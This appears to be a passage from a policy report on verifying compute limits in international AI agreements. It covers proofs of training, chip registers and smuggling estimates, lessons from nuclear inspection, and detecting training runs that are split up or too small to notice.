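An auditor would need relatively few checks to detect a training run larger than declared. A model larger than declared would not match the commitment to its starting weights, and extra training steps would produce extra traffic. If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would contain data outside the commitment, so checking seven random steps would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding one. If it used 10% more, the auditor would need to check 49 steps for the same chance.

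Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce each step exactly. They measured a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% on eight chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, but the slowdown may be larger on clusters that split models in more complicated ways. Proving one full step would cost about $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A broad mix of checks would cost about $326,000, while checks aimed only at the compute threshold would cost $15,000–25,000.

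These figures describe a system that doesn't exist. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the complete backward pass of a large language model using the number formats that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They also need faster ways to run part of the model in a fixed order, and a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers inside the model. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

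The first version would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. So it could not have covered DeepSeek's V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model, or the reinforcement learning used to train R1.

Proofs about finished models are closer to practical use. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. This could support an operator's claim that its chips were busy with inference.

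*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a private model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't adjust the model to the questions. An auditor could use the result to estimate training compute for a model that outsiders can't use, though estimates based on performance have large errors. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model, or that the committed model is the developer's best.

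### When a check fails

A false explanation should fail some of these checks, but so will some honest records. A memory fault can change a number without stopping the program. An engineer may have recorded the wrong software version, or the auditor's program may contain a bug. Cankaya warns that the checks will deter less cheating if operators can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, but that false accusations will quickly destroy the agreement if auditors treat every failure as cheating.

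| What the auditor finds | Possible innocent cause | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't supply the data behind a hash | Lost or damaged storage | In Cankaya's design, none: the operator fails the check |
| A re-run gives slightly different weights | Rounding | Compare with a limit set in advance, or log enough detail for an exact re-run |
| A re-run gives a clearly different result | Memory fault, wrong settings or a software bug | Repeat it on other machines, then check nearby steps |
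| The auditing computers disagree | A fault in one of them | Withhold the verdict and examine the computers |
| The taps recorded more steps than the operator declared | Steps repeated after a crash | Compare the extra traffic with crash records |

An honest training run can contain more steps than its final transcript, because after a crash the developer may have to repeat any steps since the last saved copy of the model. Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips.

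Silent errors are harder to deal with because they leave no crash record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The 90-day run on 6,400 chips takes 13.8 million chip-hours, so it would have roughly 140 to 1,400 such errors. If the developer saved 100 copies of the weights, most of the intervals between them would contain at least one error, and an exact comparison would fail even for an honest run. Checking single steps works better because, in a run of 100,000 steps, errors would affect at most 1.4% of them. A re-run of the next step would also start from the weights the developer had, including any error, so one fault would not make all the later checks fail.

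A single mismatch proves very little, but the pattern of mismatches can help distinguish hardware faults from a false record. Mismatches caused by random faults should be scattered, or clustered around a faulty chip or an overheated rack. A false account of a large run should produce mismatches wherever the auditor tests the false part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a statistical test for telling the two apart as an open problem, since a careful violator could try to make its changes resemble hardware faults. To develop such a test, researchers would first have to measure how current chips fail.

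The auditor also needs to know how often honest work fails a check. If the rate is 0.1%, 3,000 checks would produce three innocent failures on average. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 chips would add about 24 more, which would be obvious. In a fleet of 1.2 million chips it would add only two, and five failures instead of three could easily be chance. With 50,000 checks of the larger fleet, the auditor would expect 50 failures from an honest operator and 83 from one hiding the run. That difference is clear, but only if the 0.1% rate is accurate.

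Cankaya proposes testing the system before use to find the typical false alarms and their causes. The two sides would also agree on a maximum rate of faults, and on a series of steps in which the operator discloses more each time, until they can tell whether a mismatch came from a technical error or from cheating. The draft does not specify those steps or what an investigation would involve. Cankaya describes the latter as partly a political question and asks readers for suggestions based on experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspections.

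## Chips and data centres missing from the records

Hash commitments, re-runs and network taps test an operator's account of the chips it has declared. The operator in the earlier example, which declared only 36,000 of its 40,000 H100s, could pass all these tests while training a model on the other 4,000 in a different building. Its records would be correct but incomplete, and checking them further would not reveal the other building.

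In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the auditor has two tasks: checking what the declared clusters did, and establishing that no others exist, either in hidden parts of known data centres or in separate buildings. A large number of scattered chips under one owner's control also counts as a cluster. The two tasks can't be entirely separated, because an operator could combine a small hidden cluster with some unexplained time on its declared chips, each too small to attract attention. One remedy in the paper is to look, in each task, for violations half as large as the agreement's limit.

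### Tracing chips from the factory

Searching for hidden chips can never prove that there are none. Subtraction comes closer:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips accounted for − chips scrapped

If sales records show that an operator received 40,000 H100s, but it can present only 36,000 and prove that it scrapped 500, then 3,500 are missing.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through a register than hunt for secret data centres. Very few factories make advanced chips, so the register can start there, while a covert data centre may be hard to find. New training methods may also let several ordinary-looking sites work together on one training run. Owners would have to report any chips they hold that left the factory before the register existed, and inspectors would have to count them. Cameras could then show whether any chips leave the site.

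The register would have to be extremely accurate. If the world's stock is now about 45 million H100-equivalents, 3,200 of them, or one in 14,000, would be enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. A run of the same length at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need ten times as many, or one in 1,400.

An auditor can test a register by picking serial numbers at random and asking the owners to produce the chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 3,200 are missing from the world's stock, a 95% chance requires about 42,000 checks. If honest owners also lose track of one chip in 1,000 through resale, scrapping and clerical mistakes, those 42,000 checks would turn up about 42 innocent cases and three hidden chips. A worldwide sample is good at exposing large diversions, but the auditor would have to investigate every chip the sample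 finds missing to find a single hidden cluster.

Newer chips could also report where they are. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 750 kilometres away if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Somebody would also have to save the replies for a later audit.

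### Six layers, and what survives of them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to cover every task, including the search for undeclared clusters. The first layer uses features built into the chips. To counter hidden clusters, the chips would run at full speed only if they regularly received confirmation that their owner was complying. A secret data centre full of such chips would soon become useless, though the chips would need much stronger protection against tampering than today's chips have.

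The second and third layers use network taps and physical sensors. Nobody can attach these to a building they don't know about, so for this task both layers rely instead on checking each chip's chain of custody from manufacture to destruction, or on putting the lock in a sealed server rather than in the chip.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. All three depend on how many people know about a run. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government could use a much smaller group of carefully vetted staff, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

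This scheme uses satellite images, supplier documents, financial audits and site inspections only as supplements, because a determined operator can get around each of them, for instance by forging documents or building underground. But evading one check can expose the operator to another. Few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, for example, and hiring one means more people could report the operator.

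Electricity records can also help find unrecorded data centres. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and the rest of the servers, 4,000 H100s draw about four megawatts. An electricity bill can show that a supposed warehouse uses far too much power, but a supposed factory may not stand out, because a real one may use just as much.

| Evidence about undeclared chips | What an auditor could still read years later |
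|---|---|
| Locked chips or servers | The list of permissions to run, if somebody saved it |
| Chain of custody | Sales, export and inspection records; perhaps the chips themselves |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Memories and private documents, while witnesses remain reachable |
| National intelligence | Stored reports and intercepts, usually secret |
| Satellite images | Archived pictures, if a satellite photographed the site at the time |
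| Electricity use | Bills and yearly totals, but seldom detailed readings |
| Supplier documents and financial audits | Invoices, until the legal retention period ends |

Most of the lasting evidence is about buying chips and constructing buildings. Years later, an auditor may therefore be able to show that a hidden cluster existed but not what it computed. Former employees are the main exception, since they may remember the model trained there.

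### How many chips are already missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how well anyone can account for chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and both the government and Nvidia have reasons to know where the chips go. Even so, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

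Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach this figure. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in criminal cases and news investigations to have been diverted or missing. Epoch AI discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then assumed that investigators had discovered about a quarter of all diversion, which gave 530,000. It based that discovery rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the top of each range is around ten times the bottom.

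At 40% utilisation, the median estimate converts to

660,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year

where the second number is FLOP per second for one H100 and the third is the seconds in a year.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP a year | Runs of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, low end of the 90% range | 290,000 | 3.7 × 10^27 | 370 |
| Smuggled, earlier ChinaTalk estimate | 452,000 | 5.7 × 10^27 | 570 |
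| Smuggled, median | 660,000 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 830 |
| Smuggled, high end of the 90% range | 1.6 million | 2.0 × 10^28 | 2,000 |

These totals measure capacity, and many of the chips are probably in small groups that could not train a large model together. But half a percent of the median would be enough for one 90-day run at the European threshold. The chips are missing from American records but may appear in Chinese ones. Selling them inside China is legal, so their owners might declare them under an agreement between the two countries.

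The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how an auditor might notice missing chips. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents. With more than a third of the chips missing, an auditor who asked to see ten at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The gap does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

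Trade statistics are useful long after the event because two governments record the same shipment. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That price is the average implied by the largest American smuggling indictment. But the statistics don't show what was in the servers. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the American government had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

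Individual documents are more specific but cover much less of the total. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of servers in that indictment. Chinese procurement records showed universities and research institutes buying another 56 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

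Online advertisements are another source of evidence. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 (CNAS, 2025). CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can delete an advertisement at any time.

Outsiders' estimates of the total stock are not yet precise enough for the subtraction. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, because an earlier version had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was larger than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. Manufacturers' sales records would be much better, but an auditor would need the legal power to obtain them and to trace each chip through later resales.

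### How inspectors reconstructed nuclear production

Nuclear inspectors have also had to deal with undeclared material, and have sometimes reconstructed decades of production. South Africa had produced highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, for more than a decade before it agreed to international inspection in September 1991. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the agency tested whether the country's declaration was complete.

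Inspectors compared the declared output of a pilot enrichment plant with records of its electricity use, equipment and uranium shipments. They checked the records at random and examined periods of changing production in detail. They also calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The amount that entered the plant should have equalled the amount in the product, the depleted uranium left as waste and the remaining stock. The amounts did not match, possibly because the plant's managers had seen little value in the depleted uranium and had not measured it carefully. The other records were consistent over about 15 years, and the agency found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete.

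The auditors were lucky that South Africa still had many records from the mid-1970s, because safeguards agreements required countries to keep them for only five years. The electricity data went back only to 1980.

Six months after the agency's report, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly set out to build seven nuclear devices and had later destroyed the capability (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995, *在南非的核查*, "Verification in South Africa"). The agency added weapons specialists to its team. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, it had concluded by September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declaration, once inspectors counted the material used in weapons. The first audit had therefore tested quantities reasonably well, but it had not uncovered the weapons programme. An audit of computing could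 fail in the same way, by matching the total FLOP to the declared chips without discovering that some of that computation had trained a secret model.

In North Korea, physical samples contradicted the government's May 1992 declaration that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and waste from the same campaign should match the plutonium. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

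Within months, the samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but the agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors needed more access to measure the violation, so the agency asked to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the request relied on another country's information. In April 1993 the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

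*Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) proposed a way to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made without trusting its records. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change impurities in the graphite blocks around the fuel. Some of the resulting atoms, such as calcium-41 and nickel-59, last for many thousands of years. An inspector takes small samples of graphite from several places, measures these atoms to work out how many neutrons passed through, and uses a computer model of the reactor to calculate the plutonium estimate.

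Fetter expected the method to be accurate to about 10%. American researchers later switched to comparing different isotopes of the same element and tested the method on a full-size British power reactor in 1995–96. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports a standard error below 2% for well-understood graphite reactors. For a reactor that made five tonnes of plutonium, 2% is 100 kilograms, enough for about 12 bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. The method also can't distinguish plutonium production from tritium production, which uses up neutrons too.

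Enriched uranium is harder to trace than plutonium. Fetter suggested measuring a rarer isotope, uranium-234, in the waste. Making weapons-grade uranium instead of ordinary reactor fuel changes its ratio to uranium-235 by 10–12%, but the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10%. Wood and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 120 tonnes for Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium, compared with eight tonnes for its plutonium. Researchers are still developing other methods, including a statistical technique for working out how a reactor operated from the waste left after plutonium separation (Jung, 2026, *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste*).

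Governments have found gaps even in their records of their own plutonium. The United States' accounts differ from its inventory by 2.4 tonnes and Britain's by 0.29 tonnes, and both governments attribute the differences to poor early records and measurements. A chip register would probably contain unintentional gaps too, although chips have serial numbers and are easier to count than plutonium in pipes and waste tanks.

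### Where the comparison fails

Chips keep no physical record of past work comparable to a nuclear reactor's irradiated graphite, which inspectors can use to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. The heat from chips dissipates within minutes, and their memory holds only recent work, which is lost when the power goes off. Heavy use wears chips out, but so do age, heat and voltage, so wear is at best a rough sign of how much work a chip has done. The trained model lasts, but the operator can copy it onto a disk and remove it from the building.

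The nuclear comparison works better for capacity. Inspectors can count chips as they count the stages of an enrichment plant, and both kinds of equipment have lawful and forbidden uses. Fetter notes that an operator could convert a plant that makes a small amount of weapons-grade uranium into one that makes a lot of reactor fuel, possibly without inspectors noticing. The plant's waste may help to show which it made. Inspectors who find an undeclared cluster can calculate the most computation it could have done since its delivery, but the chips themselves won't show whether it did any.

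Records therefore matter much more in computing, and they are less trustworthy. Fetter argued that experts who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history for it. Inspectors could at least date old paper records by their fibres and ink, but an operator can change computer files without leaving a trace. Shavit wants chips to store hashes of weight snapshots, which would be an artificial substitute for the graphite, providing lasting evidence of the work itself. But somebody has to build this feature into the chips before the run, and an operator planning a hidden cluster would look for chips without it.

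### What inspectors learn besides compliance

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, argues that each gain in assurance can expose more secrets. It begins with the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting each other's territory. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more certainty but also more opportunities for spying, and no technical calculation could settle how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required such inspections.

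The article applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Chip counts, outages and usage reports could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, even brief reports might reveal when a new model is due. Better analysis software would find more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. If the two sides responded by sharing less, domestic opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining doubt and demand more access. The article therefore argues that monitoring systems should be "filterable", so that the inspected country can confirm that inspectors receive evidence of compliance and little else. It calls it a conjecture that this is feasible against a capable government.

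The problem is particularly serious for audits of past training because they depend on records kept for years. A country that hands over data today has to consider what others could learn from it with better software in 2030. The hash-based designs reduce this risk because the operator keeps the files and the auditor stores only their hashes.

A search for missing chips also needs less sensitive information than a check on how declared chips were used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that declarations of ownership contain no model weights or algorithms. An enemy could use these declarations to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Chips that report their location could reveal only the general area. Neither declarations nor location reports help with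 a suspected secret site on a military base, which somebody has to inspect in person, as in North Korea.

An operator could keep most of its chip register private by committing to the whole list with a hash. The auditor would then pick serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records, and the operator would reveal only those entries and produce those chips. But in this scheme, the auditor can't look for smaller hidden clusters without also learning the locations of smaller declared ones. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing this, but they also have a 95% chance of including a chip from any given site that holds 1% of the stock. To find a missing 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, which would probably reveal most sites that hold 0.1%.

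## Runs too small or too divided to be seen

An auditor with a complete register of chips and honest logs could still miss some training runs. A run may be so small that a random sample of chips rarely includes one it used. A large run can also escape notice if the developer splits it across time, places or accounts so that no single job looks big enough for the rule to apply. Researchers call this compute structuring, by analogy with bank customers who split a large transfer into small ones to avoid a report.

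A small run leaves little evidence anywhere. A divided run uses at least as much computation as an undivided one, so the evidence exists, but the auditor has to combine the pieces.

### How small a run can an auditor find?

Shavit's sampling formula shows how quickly the work grows as the target shrinks. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run requires:

| Computation beyond the threshold | Comparable model | H100s needed for a year at full speed | Inspections a year |
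|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 314 | 771 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP | Google's PaLM | 82 | 2,980 |
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | OpenAI's GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 |
| 10^22 FLOP | None in Shavit's table | 0.3 | 764,000 |

Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, requires inspecting almost a quarter of the fleet every year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, a single company would need 24 inspectors. The world's present stock of about 45 million H100-equivalents would require about 10.9 million inspections a year and 10,900 inspectors.

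For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives more than seven inspections of every chip each year, so random sampling no longer makes sense. Reading every chip once a year would take only 100,000 inspections and would eventually find the run, because the hashes stay on the chips. But the fleet would produce about 3.7 million snapshots a year, nearly all from lawful work, and the operator would have to explain each one. A single server with eight H100s could complete such a run in 36 days at 40% utilisation, for about €14,000.

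For this fleet, the smallest threshold that an auditor can enforce with n inspections a year is roughly

H ≈ 7.6 × 10^27 / n

so 1,000 inspections are enough for a threshold of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 for one of 7.6 × 10^23. As before, the 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold.

More inspections help only if the chips that did the training are among those being sampled. If the operator has exempted 1% of its fleet from monitoring, an auditor could inspect all the remaining chips daily and still not rule out a run above the EU's threshold, because 1,000 chips can complete one in a year. Exempted and missing chips therefore probably limit an audit of a large fleet more than a shortage of inspectors does.

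Gaming cards are another source of unmonitored computation. Shavit leaves them out because enforcing rules on them would mean watching what people do on their own computers. In 2023 he expected their slow connections to make them impractical for large runs. An H100 exchanges data with nearby chips at up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a leading gaming card at the time.

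Volunteers have since trained a fairly large model mostly on such cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which 330 contributors connected by the internet trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the parameter formula, this took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, roughly as many as 22 H100s would at 40% utilisation. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a network of this kind would need about 48,000 contributors, almost 150 times as many. For now, home computers make runs of 10^22 FLOP practically impossible to police, but these computers are a minor concern at the European threshold.

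### Do small runs matter?

The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses a 2024 estimate that it falls by two-thirds every year. The estimate concerns the efficiency of training itself, so it leaves out much of what developers have since gained by training models to reason. If the rate still holds, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three, which is not much more than GPT-3 took.

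An auditor who wanted to keep catching runs with the same capability would have to triple the number of inspections each year, even if the number of chips stayed constant. The world's stock of chips is also growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so a worldwide inspectorate would have to increase its inspections about tenfold each year. Shavit's formula requires 347,000 inspections today, and it would require 3.4 million by the end of 2027 and 34 million a year later.

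Developers can also start from an existing model. The fine-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, would take one server with eight H100s less than two days. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the eight chips would record one or two snapshots in total.

Small additional runs can add useful abilities. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens. This took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. The chatbot solved 26% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 11% for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

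Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a model that someone else trained. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which more than 800 machines connected over the internet generated answers to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took four times as much computation as adjusting the weights, so most of the project's computation would have looked like inference to an auditor.

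Distillation reduces the computation needed to train a model because the developer of the stronger model has already done most of the discovery work. None of that work appears in the records of the developer training the new model. Shavit acknowledges that developers can often achieve a single narrow capability with much less compute than a general model needs.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B. No realistic compute threshold would cover such fine-tuning, and Seferis and Fist regard it as a separate problem for models whose weights are public. They would like removing the safeguards to cost about as much as training the model, and mention one early method that tries to do this.

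They are less worried about developers who build on existing models to reach new capabilities. If a dangerous capability takes 100 times as much computation as today's models, they argue, starting from one of those models reduces the computation needed by only about 1%. The reduction would be much larger if somebody published a model that fell just short of the capability. The remaining step could then be a small run, which the auditor would probably miss.

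The usual reply is that compute rules are meant for the frontier. Shavit argues that the largest runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before, which are the ones society most needs time to adapt to. These runs are also becoming slightly easier to detect. Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips, so each new leading run uses a larger share of the stock and an auditor needs fewer samples to find it.

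A training run of fixed size quickly becomes a small part of one company's computing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. By the end of 2027, another Microsoft site should be able to complete more than 225 a month, so one run would use less than half a percent of its monthly capacity.

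The reply is convincing for a rule meant to give governments early notice of new capabilities, but not for one meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^23 in a little over six. A threshold enforced by audits can delay the spread of such a capability only briefly unless the authorities keep lowering the threshold, and they would then be looking for runs too small to find.

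### Adding up the parts of a divided run

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for finding large runs that a developer has divided among cloud accounts. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run, and that these companies know their customers' identities and record the size, duration and network traffic of every job. The companies would share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using coded identifiers instead of names. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more to train would be out of date.

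One algorithm classifies individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the algorithm accepts this. Otherwise, it compares three properties of the job with preset thresholds: total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies the job as training if all three thresholds are reached, as "potentially training" if one or two are, and as something else if none are.

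The limit on the total has to be well below the legal threshold, since each job may be only part of a run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for the American threshold of 10^26.

The other algorithm looks for combinations of these jobs. For every period in a customer's history, it adds up jobs that ran one after another, then jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and finally both kinds together. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the rate reaches its limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

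The rate limit is the strongest part of the design, because moving a run to a new account does not change its rate. If a developer performs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on three accounts in turn, each account shows about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The limit should be low enough that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least three years, which is

10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

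Each of the three accounts exceeds this twelvefold, so each would go on the list even if nobody connected it with the others.

Disguising a run doesn't help the developer much here either. Seferis and Fist point out that a developer can add false activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Classifiers based on power or chip readings are easier to mislead, because they depend on the pattern of the work as well as its size.

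However, the paper supports all this only by argument from its assumptions. It does not test the algorithms on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how many lawful customers they would flag or how many divided runs they would miss. The second algorithm would also need work before anyone could use it, because it examines every subset of a customer's jobs, and 100 jobs have about 10^30 subsets. A shortcut is probably possible, such as looking first for the largest series of jobs that don't overlap.

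The number of false alarms could be very large. The rate limit corresponds to about 1,060 H100s at full speed. Because the algorithm uses a job's theoretical computation, a customer who reserves that many chips would exceed the limit whatever they run on them. Renting them for a year costs around €19 million at €2 per chip-hour, which many companies that serve chatbots or run scientific simulations could spend. For the European threshold, the limit is only 106 H100s.

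Being flagged would therefore mean little more than being a large customer. Seferis and Fist consider this acceptable because so few companies can afford a leading training run, but far more companies can afford 1,000 chips than 32,000. The American export rule of November 2026 already requires suppliers to look closely at some overseas customers with access to about 750 H100s, so checks at this scale are conceivable. They would be a starting point, and somebody would still have to find out what each customer did.

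### Runs divided over time

A developer may train a model in stages for ordinary reasons, such as pausing to prepare new data, moving to cheaper chips, or returning to an old model a year later. Thresholds based on cumulative compute apply to the total across all stages, so an auditor has to link the stages whether or not the developer meant to hide anything.

Adding up a customer's successive jobs doesn't show that they belong to the same model. A company that trains six separate models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 1.2 × 10^25 in total, but none of its models is above the EU's threshold. Seferis and Fist's algorithm would treat it like a company that trained one model in six stages. The algorithm also sets no time limit on its total, so a customer with only 500 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in its seventh year if its jobs looked enough like training for the algorithm to count them.

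The movement of weights would be better evidence. A continued run has to load the partly trained model, while a new run needs only code and text at the start. A model with 100 billion parameters would require a transfer of at least 200 gigabytes before the work begins. If one provider recorded a transfer of that size out of a cluster, and another recorded a similar one arriving a day later, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the two jobs were stages of one run. But a company that moves a finished model to a new provider to serve users produces the same traffic.

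Monitoring records can also expire before a long run ends. AWS keeps hourly values for 455 days, about three months less than the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a run. If a developer took the full 18 months, the readings from the first stage would be gone by the end. Invoices would still show the chip-hours, but probably not the transfers.

### Runs divided over places or accounts

If a developer divides a run among several providers at the same time, each provider records only part of the run's rate and part of its total. Seferis and Fist use the same rate limit for single jobs as for whole runs because, they argue, rates don't add up. That is true of successive jobs, but the rates of simultaneous jobs do add up, so the limit for single jobs would have to be lower, which would flag an even larger number of lawful customers.

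The paper's assumption about the number of cloud companies is also too optimistic. Fewer than ten may be able to host a whole leading run, but many more could host part of one. An auditor would need records from all of them, including foreign companies, as well as from developers that combine rented chips with their own. Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that cloud companies could begin sharing information voluntarily.

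The records would also have to identify customers consistently. The second algorithm starts from one customer's identifier, so it would not add up jobs from a parent company and its subsidiaries unless somebody had already linked the companies. Banks face a similar problem when they try to detect money laundering. Coded identifiers protect privacy but make companies harder to link, unless every provider bases the codes on the same information about who ultimately owns the customer.

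For simultaneous jobs, the algorithm also works only if the parts of a run exchange visible amounts of data. When Seferis and Fist wrote their paper, researchers had tested low-communication training on only four servers with eight chips each, and on models of up to a billion parameters. The technique has since advanced a good deal.

### Training across distant sites in 2026

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems such training creates, distinguishes large companies that spread a run over their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet. Large companies have split runs this way for several years. The web page *multicluster training* quotes Google's Thomas Kurian as saying that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart.

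Companies are now building networks that let several data centres work on one training run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centres, and in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* a manager says that a group of sites can support a single training job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing similar links because the largest clusters need more power and space than one site can provide. Smaller customers can rent such a system. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that a cloud company rents out two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster.

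Training across very distant sites may not become normal soon. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts.

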